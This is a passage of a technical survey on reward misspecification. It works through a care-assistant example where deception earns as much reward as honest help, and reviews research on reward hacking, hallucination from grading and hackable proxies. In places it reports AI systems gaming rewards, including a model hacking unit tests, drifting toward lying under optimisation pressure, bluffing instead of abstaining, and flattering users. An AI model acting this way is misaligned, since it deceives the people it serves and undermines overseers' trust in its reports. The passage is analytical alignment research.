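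Sinha and colleagues consider this collapse inevitable even with a KL penalty, but the penalty changes the objective, and at the new optimum the ratio is four to one again. This helps little if the starting ratio was bad. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the form of the penalty determines which distributions can be optimal. It also finds that with a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimum itself tends to concentrate on one high-reward region, so better optimisation would not restore the variety.

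There is also evidence that reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point even when the objective doesn't require it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports experiments with language models and robotic models in which, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find those with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. For the care assistant, the closest policy that always earns 2 is the one that picks L 80 per cent of the time.

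Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. They tested this on a two-dimensional grid with several equally good targets, where the standard method had settled on one. The distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. The correction suits outcomes that are equally good, which M and L are not. It would make the care assistant choose M and L equally often, which would improve a model that mostly deceived but make a mostly honest model deceive more.

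### What the agent can still tell apart

The assistant can still tell M from L, because its policy takes the state as input, not the reward. It may therefore choose M for reasons unrelated to r, such as habits of honesty from its earlier training.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, goes further and argues that reward does not, in general, give a trained agent its goal. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which make an agent's rewarded actions more likely in similar situations. Turner describes a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot was responding to the trash and the can, so training strengthens its trash-handling. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it has no trained tendency to press it.

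Training selects agents for high reward, but Turner says it selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up maximising reward, but Turner argues that they don't apply to real agents, which cannot safely try every action.

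If Turner is right, a reward of 2 for L strengthens whatever produced the lie, and the assistant may then lie in situations that the designer never considered. Rewarding M strengthens honest habits in the same way, so the balance again depends on which the assistant produces more often. The tie between M and L therefore affects what the assistant learns, whereas on the usual reading it means that the agent should be indifferent between them.

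The replies to the essay mostly concern how far its claim goes. Olli Järviniemi agrees in a review that agents don't maximise reward by definition, but later adds that they may well end up pursuing it, citing Claude Sonnet 3.7's hacking of unit tests meant to check its code. The title of a December 2025 reply denies that such reward hacking shows that reward is the optimisation target. Turner also reports disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, who had argued at a workshop that trained policies will maximise reward by default. One commenter suspected that the two were talking about different things, since training can search for a high-reward policy without producing one that pursues reward. Turner thought Bengio did mean the trained policies.

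The fixed-ratio result holds either way, because it concerns which policy scores best, not what the agent wants. But the dispute matters for what happens after training. An agent that has come to pursue reward itself would have no reason to prefer M. An agent that hasn't may keep its honest habits, although r does nothing to preserve them. Turner's essay does not analyse pretrained language models that then go through reinforcement learning, which is the case most designers now face. A designer who relies on a model's existing honesty should measure how often it lies before and after training.

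### When ambiguity about the reward is harmless

Designers often have to infer a reward function from people's choices, and many different functions may fit the same choices. The distinction lost is then between reward functions rather than between states. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe this loss with an invariance partition. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into observations. The invariance partition of f groups all reward functions so that R₁ and R₂ are in the same group exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). Even unlimited data can only identify which group contains the true reward function.

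Whether that is good enough depends on the use. If g is what the designer wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy, the ambiguity is harmless when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

This is the same idea as the test for harmless ties between outcomes, which asked whether the reward settles the moral value.

Suppose an expert carer, who can choose any of the four outcomes, always picks M. A reward of h − wd explains this for every deception weight w above 3. Weights of 4 and 6 are therefore in the same group, and the difference between them doesn't matter if the assistant always has the same four options. But if M becomes unavailable, an assistant with a weight of 4 picks L, which has a reward of 1, and an assistant with a weight of 6 picks N.

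Skalse and colleagues prove that a change in the environment can do much more damage than this if the reward depends on the resulting state. Suppose a sedative makes half of patients sleep well and half feel dizzy. Rewards of 2 for sleep and 0 for dizziness average 1, and so do rewards of 100 and −98. Some kinds of data reveal only the average. If the assistant then moves to a ward where 90 per cent of patients feel dizzy, the first pair averages 0.2 and the second −78.2. In general, the learned reward could assign any average to an action whose effects have changed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds that ambiguity that is harmless at one discount factor can change the ranking of policies at another.

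Computation cannot make an ambiguous source less ambiguous, just as it cannot recover the lost bit. Combining two sources can help if each settles something the other leaves open. One option is to use data from several environments. For example, watching the expert when M is unavailable would show whether the weight is above or below 5.

Noisy choices can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. A perfectly consistent judge prefers M to L whether the weight is 4 or 6. But if the judge makes mistakes, and makes fewer of them when the difference in value is larger, the weight can be inferred from how often the judge picks M. Under the standard model of such mistakes, that is about 73 per cent of the time with a weight of 4, and 95 per cent with a weight of 6. This inference requires plenty of data and a correct model of the mistakes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people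 seldom fit such models exactly.

### A finer reward model can expose a cycle

The natural response to a harmful tie is to make the reward more detailed, so that M and L get different values. Dong and colleagues show that this may reveal a different problem when the reward is learned from many people's judgments. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare pairs of responses and a reward model is trained to predict their choices. The model converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then converts the embedding into a score, so two responses with the same embedding always get the same reward.

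For each pair of responses, let p be the probability that an annotator chosen at random prefers the first. Let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that the embedding cannot distinguish from this one. Finally, let q be the probability that the reward model predicts, q = 1/(1 + e^(−Δr)), where Δr is the difference between the two rewards. Dong and colleagues measure how much worse the model's predictions are than the best possible ones, and prove that this excess loss splits exactly into two parts:

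excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ q).

The first part, the embedding loss, comes from treating different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the reward's predictions are from the preferences that the embedding preserves. If no scalar reward fits those preferences, the agreement cost cannot be zero.

The example has three responses with the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Annotators favour the first response over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each in two-thirds of their choices. This cycle can arise even when every annotator is consistent, if a third of them rank the responses 1, 2, 3 from best to worst, another third rank them 2, 3, 1, and the rest rank them 3, 1, 2.

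An embedding that keeps only the first feature cannot distinguish the first response from the third. Both therefore get the same reward, which predicts an even split, but the annotators favour the third by two to one. An embedding with both features separates all three responses, but no reward function fits the annotators' preferences. Each two-to-one preference requires a reward difference of log 2, so the three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, but the differences between any three numbers taken around a cycle add up to zero.

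Working out the loss for the best-fitting reward, with both responses in each pair drawn independently and at random, gives these figures:

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The extra feature moves the whole loss from one column to the other. It removes the collapse and makes the disagreement visible, but it doesn't reduce the loss, because the best reward gives all three responses the same score with or without it. A designer who saw the first row could still reasonably try adding features.

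Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the loss. It holds for any reward whose predictions are no more lopsided than the preferences visible through the embedding:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2)P.

Here e is the average squared difference between p and p̃, which can only fall as the embedding gets finer. P is the probability that three random responses form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least a margin δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a very lopsided majority. The factor ℓ is log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). A constant embedding shows no cycles, and the guaranteed minimum for P can only rise as the embedding gets finer. In the example, with δ = 1/6, the bound is 0.037 for the coarse embedding, which is nearly the exact loss, and 0.012 for the fine one, which is only about a third of the loss.

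Tests of the theory used synthetic data and three sets of real preferences: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). Two pretrained language encoders supplied the embeddings for the real data. As the embeddings grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate size. The same pattern appeared with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

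If a larger embedding keeps everything in the smaller one, the best reward built on it can't do worse, because it need not use the new features. The rise in total loss past the intermediate minimum must therefore come partly from how the rewards were fitted, and it doesn't show that a coarser reward model is better in principle. The cycles are a more solid finding, because better fitting can't remove them.

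Training the embedding and the reward together does not automatically find the right balance either. In a synthetic test, Dong and colleagues alternated for ten rounds between fitting a reward and shifting the responses towards those it favoured. The total loss and the embedding loss both grew, while the agreement loss rose or fell depending on the size of the embedding. They prove that this process can settle only where the reward is constant on the data and so no longer ranks anything.

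If the care assistant's reward model can't detect deception, it also can't show that annotators disagree about it. Once the model can detect deception, the designer may find that the annotators' pooled preferences among M, L and N form a cycle. A better embedding won't settle whose judgment counts, so some person or rule has to decide.

### Giving "I don't know" the same mark as a wrong answer

One widespread and harmful tie is between a language model that admits it doesn't know and one that invents an answer. Both score 0 on most tests, which give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale could still place such an answer below one containing made-up facts.

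This tie creates a strict preference for bluffing, rather than just leaving the choice to the starting policy, because a guess scores the same as abstaining if it is wrong and higher if it is right. An unsure model that abstains is certain to score 0, while one that guesses with a 30 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal under such grading, whatever the model believes about the right answer.

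Kalai and colleagues give an example of the behaviour that this grading encourages. Asked for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, the model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also show that a model will make some errors regardless of grading, just from learning the statistics of text, particularly about facts that appear only once in its training data. They argue that grading lets such errors persist, because developers tune models to do well on these tests. They don't measure how much of the problem grading explains.

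Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with 0 for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above 0 exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3 points, although the paper prints 2. A designer can get the same behaviour by leaving wrong answers at 0 and giving t points for "I don't know", since the two scales differ only by a positive affine change. One number is enough to break this tie, as long as it takes three values instead of two.

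Later work has applied the idea to training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives "I don't know" its own reward and reports that the size of this reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the criticism of benchmarks to reward models, and warns that rewarding long, confident replies pushes a model towards detailed fabrications.

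Three values still leave some ties. Kalai and colleagues call their own scheme a "false trichotomy" because it gives all wrong answers the same score, however serious the error. A care assistant that misremembers a birthday would lose as many points as one that misstates a dose. A reward for abstaining helps only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models give false answers not only by guessing but also by reproducing common human misconceptions. A model that is confident in a misconception will still answer, because its estimated score for answering is high.

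## Defining and bounding the gap on one moral dimension

A difference between reward and moral value is meaningful only if both are on a common scale. The care assistant's reward r gives L (large help by deceiving) a score of 2, while its moral value under v is −1, a difference of 3. Utilities are unique only up to a positive affine change, so an optimiser behaves the same way if the designer replaces r with 10r + 7. But L then scores 27, which differs from its moral value by 28, and N, which r scored correctly, would appear to be off by 7.

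### Putting reward and value on one scale

To calibrate a reward, the designer picks two reference outcomes whose scores should be right, then scales and shifts the reward until it equals v on both. N and M are natural choices because both are honest and the doubt is about deception. Their scores under 10r + 7 are 7 and 27, while their values under v are 0 and 2. Subtracting 7 and dividing by 10 recovers r.

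The choice of references matters. If the designer calibrates on L and S instead, the reward has to fall by 3 everywhere:

| Outcome | Value v | Reward, calibrated on N and M | Gap | Reward, calibrated on L and S | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| M | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| L | −1 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| S | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The second calibration hides the gap where the assistant lies and creates a false one where it is honest, so an auditor who checked only the lies would find nothing wrong. The designer should therefore choose the references before looking at the disputed outcomes, and choose ones whose value people agree on. N and S can't both be references, because r gives them the same reward and no rescaling can make equal rewards differ.

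The size of a gap can also mislead because it depends on the units. Dividing both r and v by 1,000 shrinks the gap at L from 3 to 0.003 and changes nothing else. Reporting a gap as a share of the range of v is safer. Here v runs from −3 to 2, so a gap of 3 is 60 per cent of the range.

### Gap and regret

With N and M as references, the pointwise gap is v(x) − r(x). Its size, |v(x) − r(x)|, is 0 for N and M and 3 for L and S. The average gap weights these sizes by how often each outcome occurs, so it is 1.5 if all four are equally likely. The worst-case gap, e, is the largest size, 3.

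Regret measures the damage to behaviour as the moral value of the best available choice minus that of the choice the optimiser makes, so it depends on the options. If the assistant can choose only N or L, it picks L and the regret is 1. If it can choose M or L, the regret is 0 or 3, depending on how the assistant breaks the tie. No set of options produces a regret above 3.

A large gap need not cause any regret. The reward v³/4 agrees with v on N and M but assigns −0.25 to L and −6.75 to S. Its worst gap is 3.75, larger than that of r, yet it causes no regret when outcomes are certain because it ranks N, M, L and S in the same order as v.

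### Two elementary bounds

A small enough gap does guarantee a small regret. Let x\* be the option with the highest moral value and x̂ the one with the highest reward. If the gap is at most e everywhere, then

v(x\*) ≤ r(x\*) + e ≤ r(x̂) + e ≤ v(x̂) + 2e.

The first and last steps use the bound on the gap, and the middle step holds because x̂ has the highest reward. Maximising r therefore loses at most 2e. The same argument works for lotteries, since an average of gaps no larger than e is also no larger than e.

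In the example, the bound 2e is 6, which is useless because v has a range of only 5, so no choice could lose more than that. The problem is again calibration. If the designer lowers every reward by 1.5, the gap becomes 1.5 at N and M and −1.5 at L and S. Then e is 1.5 and the bound is 3, which equals the worst actual loss. So a designer gets the tightest guarantee by shifting the reward to minimize its worst gap, even if the reward no longer matches v on any outcome.

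The other bound is a lower bound on the error. Suppose that two outcomes share a reward but differ in moral value by D. Any function of the reward gives both outcomes the same number, which must be wrong by at least D/2 for one of them. For M and L, D is 3, so the error is at least 1.5. Lowering the rewards by 1.5 achieves this minimum by splitting the error evenly between M and L, but no rescaling can give them different values.

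The 2e bound also applies to systems that, without further training, sample several responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest. The response they keep is at most 2e worse than the best in the batch. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves a regret bound for this method that also grows with the reward model's largest error. It also tests a softer version, which picks a response at random but gives those with higher rewards a greater chance, and finds that this can limit the damage when the reward model is poor.

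Errors accumulate when the agent collects a reward at every step. A gap of e per step can add up to e + γe + γ²e + … = e/(1 − γ), so the bound on regret becomes 2e/(1 − γ). The same term appears in a loss bound in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), alongside others for errors in the agent's model of its environment. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per step allows a loss of up to 2 units, which equals the difference between modest help and none.

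### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

Two reference outcomes are not enough to calibrate a step-by-step reward, because rewards can differ in many more ways without changing the ranking of policies. A designer can add Ng's extra terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), or redistribute an action's reward among its possible results while keeping the average the same. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove all these harmless differences before they measure anything. Their method has three steps:

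1. Replace each reward function with a standard representative of all those that differ from it only by such changes.
2. Divide it by its overall size, so that multiplying a reward by 10 has no effect.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

For a single decision, one way to do the first step is to subtract the average reward of the options. The rewards of N, M, L and S become −1, 1, 1 and −1, and the values become 0.5, 2.5, −0.5 and −2.5. Dividing each list by the square root of its sum of squares gives −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 for r and 0.14, 0.69, −0.14, −0.69 for v. The straight-line distance between these lists is 0.94, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for opposite ones. Raising the penalty for deception from 3 to 5 reduces the distance to 0.20 and the worst loss from 3 to 1.

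Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. They also prove bounds on regret in both directions. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and d the distance. Whenever the other reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ K × (max J − min J) × d.

For some such pair, the loss is also at least k × (max J − min J) × d. The constants K and k are positive and do not depend on which two rewards the designer compares. Comparing raw reward values gives neither bound. For example, a reward close to zero and its negative have almost the same values but rank policies in opposite orders.

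These bounds cover every pair of policies, so they still apply if training stops before finding the best policy. They assume finitely many states and actions. They don't settle whether a distance of 0.2 is acceptable, which depends on the size of K.

In 49,152 comparisons of random reward functions in small simulated environments, the distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for two earlier measures. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and an equivalent version of it was 0.90 instead of the true value of 0, probably because the estimation method adds up noise. The estimates still ranked the candidate rewards in the expected order, so for now the method is better suited to comparing candidates than to certifying one.

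A more basic obstacle for moral rewards is that the calculation requires the true reward function, which the designer does not have. Researchers can still use the calculation to test a learning method on problems where they wrote the true reward themselves.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Designers who learn a reward from examples usually check its average error on other examples from the same source. Suppose the learned reward is r and L now provides 5.5 units of help, so its reward is 2.5 and its value is −0.5. If L makes up 1 per cent of the examples and the rest divide evenly between N and M, the average gap is only 0.03. But an optimiser that can choose among all three will pick L every time, which gives a gap of 3 and a regret of 2.5.

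The KL penalty from the usual fine-tuning objective, with strength β, controls how far the policy moves towards L:

| Penalty β | Share of L | Average reward | Average moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3% | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.99 | 1.84 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 2.37 | 0.13 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 2.50 | −0.50 |

The average reward increases with each row of the table, while moral value increases at first and then falls below its starting value. The reward model is the same in every row, so its error on the original examples stays at 0.03.

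*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds this effect using the reward model's squared error on its training data and a coefficient for how far the policy has moved from that data. For a policy that always picks L, the root mean squared error is √(0.01 × 3²) = 0.3. The policy picks L 100 times as often as it appears in the training data, so the root mean square of this ratio is √(0.01 × 100²) = 10. The product of the two is 3, which is exactly this policy's gap.

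Test-set accuracy therefore guarantees little about behaviour after optimisation, as Skalse and colleagues also argue. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that one should judge a learned reward by the true value of the policy it produces.

A low enough average gap would still guarantee low regret if the examples covered every outcome the optimiser could choose. If each outcome makes up at least 1 per cent of the examples, no gap can be more than 100 times the average. An average below 0.0025 therefore keeps the worst gap below 0.25 and, by the 2e bound, regret below 0.5. This guarantee is impractical for language models, because almost any particular reply has a probability far below 1 per cent.

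### Optimisation pressure and the cost of finding the errors

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, gives a formula that explains the rise and fall in the table. Let λ = 1/β stand for optimisation pressure. As λ increases, the average of any quantity f changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward:

d/dλ E[f] = Cov(f, r).

Moral value therefore rises as long as the covariance between v and r is positive across the outcomes the policy currently produces. At first, most of the variation is between N and M, and M has both higher value and higher reward. Once N has almost disappeared, the variation is between M and L, where reward rises as value falls. The covariance then turns negative, and more optimization pressure lowers moral value.

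Gaikwad applies the formula to the contexts a system deals with rather than to its responses. If the learned score is higher in contexts where feedback is unreliable, pressure increases the share of those contexts. Whether it is higher depends on the case, so the formula doesn't support the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*. The paper also describes simulations that would test the idea but gives no results.

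Its other main result concerns how much feedback it takes to find the errors. Suppose that 5 per cent of the care assistant's conversations are about medicines, and the designer doesn't know whether patients are better off with full explanations or brief ones. In these conversations, annotators favour the better kind 60 per cent of the time. Their answers about all other conversations are coin tosses. Write α for the share of difficult contexts (0.05), ε for the annotators' edge over chance (0.1), and G for the value lost, averaged over all conversations, by acting on the wrong hypothesis. For any learner that makes n queries, the expected loss under at least one of the two hypotheses is no less than

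(G/4) × exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε).

Here κ is the most information, measured as a KL divergence, that one answer about medicines can give for distinguishing the hypotheses. Only a share α of the queries are about medicines, so n queries give at most nακ on average. A standard inequality converts this bound into a minimum probability of choosing the wrong hypothesis, and a wrong choice incurs a loss of G.

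With these numbers, κ is about 0.081. The minimum loss is about 0.17G after 100 queries and 0.0043G after 1,000. The loss falls exponentially, which is hard to reconcile with a gap that always dominates.

Gaikwad then adds an oracle that flags the difficult contexts. The learner asks only about those and follows the majority of the answers. To cut the expected loss to G/10, it needs ln(10)/(2ε²), or about 115 answers. Finding that many flagged conversations requires going through about 2,303 conversations in total, so the oracle saves annotators' time but doesn't reduce the number of conversations needed. In place of an oracle, Gaikwad suggests training two preference models on different views of the data and flagging the contexts where they disagree, or looking for large errors on a separately audited sample.

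The paper's definition of wrong feedback conflicts with its proofs. In the definition, annotators favour the truly better action 60 per cent of the time under one hypothesis and 40 per cent under the other. But the better action also differs between the hypotheses, so annotators would favour full explanations 60 per cent of the time under both, and no number of queries could show which hypothesis is true. The proofs require the answers to differ, as they do in the example above. They therefore cover feedback that is weak but right more often than not. If annotators are systematically wrong and the designer has no other evidence, more of their answers won't help, with or without an oracle that flags where to ask.

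### How much the feedback can carry

Feedback can also leave a gap by carrying too little information. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) treats the person giving feedback as a two-stage communication channel. The person's wishes shape an internal judgment, which then shapes the signal the machine receives. The capacity C is the most information about those wishes that can get through both stages, averaged over contexts.

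Suppose that a patient has one of M equally likely sets of wishes, that each calls for a different action, and that any other action counts as a complete failure. Then the probability of failure is at least

1 − (C + log 2)/log M,

or zero if this is negative. Say there are four things a patient may or may not want, such as hearing about side effects or having family informed, which makes 16 combinations. A single thumbs up or down carries at most one bit. Working in bits, log 16 is 4 and log 2 is 1, so the assistant must fail at least 1 − 2/4 = 50 per cent of the time. The bound comes from Fano's inequality and is loose. One yes-or-no answer can at best narrow 16 possibilities to 8, so the true failure rate is at least 7 in 8. With only four combinations the formula gives zero, although the assistant would still fail half the time.

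As in the D/2 bound, the failure occurs because different wishes produce the same signal, and one action can't suit them all.

Cao emphasises that the bound does not depend on the size of the dataset, so adding labels alone can't overcome it. This assumes that every label concerns a new target. If a thousand patients each press one button, the assistant learns little about any one of them. But if it asks the same patient four suitable questions, it receives four bits and can identify the combination exactly, so the bound is a reason to ask each patient more. Likewise, if all the annotators are judging one shared quantity, such as the right penalty for deception, their answers accumulate, and collecting more of them can still help.

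By the formula, reducing failures to 10 per cent requires at least 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 bits for 16 combinations and 6.2 bits for 256. Cao infers that serving people with many different values needs proportionally richer feedback.

The paper pairs this lower bound with an upper one, which is the average loss on the training data plus

√((KL + log(1/δ))/(2m)).

Here m is the number of labels, δ is the tolerated chance that the bound fails, and KL measures how far training moved the model from a starting distribution fixed in advance. Cao shows that the expected KL is at most mC plus other terms, so capacity appears in both bounds. But dividing mC by 2m leaves C/2 however many labels there are. At a capacity of one bit, or 0.69 in the natural units used here, the capacity term alone adds √(0.69/2) = 0.59 to the training loss. At three bits it adds more than 1, which is the maximum possible loss.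 With 16 combinations and three bits of feedback, the two bounds together allow any failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent.

Even when paired this way, the bounds apply to the same quantity only if the training examples come from the mixture of targets used in the lower bound and the training loss equals the expected true loss given the feedback. Cao also suggests that once a model has learned everything the feedback conveys about people's wishes, further training fits the quirks of the people who gave the feedback, which might explain why models flatter their users. The bounds are compatible with that explanation but don't test it.

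## Judging whether a coarser reward is safe to maximise

The 2e bound protects a designer only if the reward is close to moral value on every outcome. A designer who deliberately drops a distinction gives up that closeness, but might settle for a guarantee that raising the reward never lowers moral value. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) work out when this guarantee holds. That depends mostly on which policies the agent can choose from.

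### Rewards that never reverse a preference

Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if they rank some pair of policies in the set in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A proxy is a simplification of the true reward if it never reverses a preference, keeps every tie, and turns at least one strict preference into a tie.

The care assistant's reward r = h − 3d fails this test because it ranks L (large help by deceiving) above N (no help), and v ranks them the other way round. Suppose the designer replaces r with an honesty check c, which gives 1 to N and M (modest honest help) and 0 to L and S. From best to worst, v ranks the outcomes M, N, L, S. The check ties the top two and ties the bottom two, but it doesn't reverse any pair. If each of the assistant's choices leads to one of the four outcomes with certainty, c is a simplification of v.

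This changes once the assistant can randomise. Plan A always produces N, so it scores 1 under c and 0 under v. Plan B produces M 90 per cent of the time and L 10 per cent, so it scores 0.9 under c and 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7 under v. The check ranks A above B and v ranks B above A, which makes the pair hackable. The rankings still conflict among plans with nearly perfect scores under c. A plan with a 99 per cent chance of M and a 1 per cent chance of L scores 1.97 under v, but its score of 0.99 under c is still lower than the score for doing nothing.

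Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every finite environment. As in Abel and colleagues' algorithm, a policy's return is a linear function of its discounted visit counts, so each reward has a single direction in which its return rises fastest. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every way can move its visit counts slightly in every direction. If two rewards have different directions of fastest increase, some third direction is less than 90 degrees from one and more than 90 degrees from the other, so moving that way raises one return and lowers the other.

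If all stochastic policies are allowed, an unhackable proxy either ranks them exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. This is still true if the only policies allowed are those close to the best proxy score, or those that are nearly deterministic.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. For example, an optimiser that starts from plan B could stop lying and keep helping, which would raise both c and v. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true one, although an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to happen to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals where the loss is below some tolerance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) relaxes the requirement further, by proving unhackability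 for only two policies, the optimal policy under the repaired reward and a reference policy.

### What survives for a finite list of policies

If the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, it can't make small adjustments in every direction, and useful coarse rewards exist. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. If each room is worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

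Blurring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each. The proxy then reverses no preference. But if the kitchen is worth 3, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together (2.5), and the proxy wrongly ranks it below them.

To show that such proxies exist in general, Skalse and colleagues start with the true reward and change it gradually until it is about to reverse a preference between two policies. The two policies must tie before their order can reverse, and the reward at that point is unhackable. Except in degenerate cases, such as a list of only two policies, the designer can do this without making all the policies tie.

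The designer can't freely choose which policies to tie, though. Suppose an assistant has two patients, A and B, starts with either one with equal probability, and decides at each step whom to see next. It earns 0 for staying with A, 3 for moving from A to B, 2 for moving from B to A, and 1.1 for staying with B. A coarser reward rounds the 1.1 down to 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the four deterministic policies have these returns:

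| Policy | True return | Return under the coarser reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 1.00 | 1 |
| Stay with the current patient | 1.10 | 1 |
| Always choose B | 3.15 | 3 |
| Alternate | 5.00 | 5 |

The rounding ties the two worst policies and keeps the rest in order. But no reward can tie only the middle two. If staying and always choosing B are equally good, and always choosing A is no better, then no single change improves on staying, so staying is optimal and alternating can't be better. A reward that never ranks alternating lower must therefore tie all four policies. Skalse and colleagues find that rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict orders in this environment, and that in each of them the designer can tie only two of the six pairs of policies without tying everything.

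Language models sample words from a probability distribution, so the stricter result for stochastic policies applies to them. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values, unless it encodes those values too. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before using it.

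### Leaving out an attribute

Hackability means only that optimisation could go wrong. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) looks for conditions under which it must go wrong. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute requires less of another. The robot maximises a proxy that increases with some attributes and ignores the rest.

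They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were above that level, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

Their example is a system that recommends online content. People care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with levels of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and its proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. It might pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which is the best possible state, with a total of 20. But if no level can fall below zero, it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, with a total of 14.1. Optimising the proxy helps people at first but eventually leaves them worse off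 than at the start.

A second theorem from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, which amounts to mathematical compactness. At least one missing attribute must also be able to fall very low.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Suppose we care equally about happiness x and beauty y, neither can be negative, and resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has x = y = 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A proxy that counts only happiness leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, which is a loss for a world that starts at (3, 3) but a small gain for one that starts at (2, 2). Both cases satisfy compactness, so it can't explain why only one goes wrong. Compactness also excludes any utility function with a limit on how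 bad things can get, although proxies can fail under those functions too.

Neth proposes a simpler condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is now above its minimum, and every state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Fully optimising the proxy then makes things worse than they are now. A designer can apply the condition by asking whether any gain in the measured attributes could make up for losing all of an unmeasured one. For the care assistant, the designer might ask whether any amount of help could make up for the patient never again hearing the truth.

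Neither theorem establishes how soon the decline begins. Neth also points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that ignore some attributes. A proxy might include every attribute but combine them too simply, for example by adding x and y when the true value weights them differently. The care assistant's reward is the second kind, because it penalises deception but gives it the wrong weight.

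### One error in the wrong place

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask what can go wrong with proxies that pass a strict test of accuracy. They define an optimiser as a procedure that takes a value function, a starting distribution over states of the world and a level of power k, and produces a new distribution with these properties:

1. At k = 0, the distribution doesn't change.
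2. The expected value of the function never falls as k rises.
3. As k grows without limit, the probability of getting a value above any level short of the highest approaches 1.
4. The expected value approaches the highest value.

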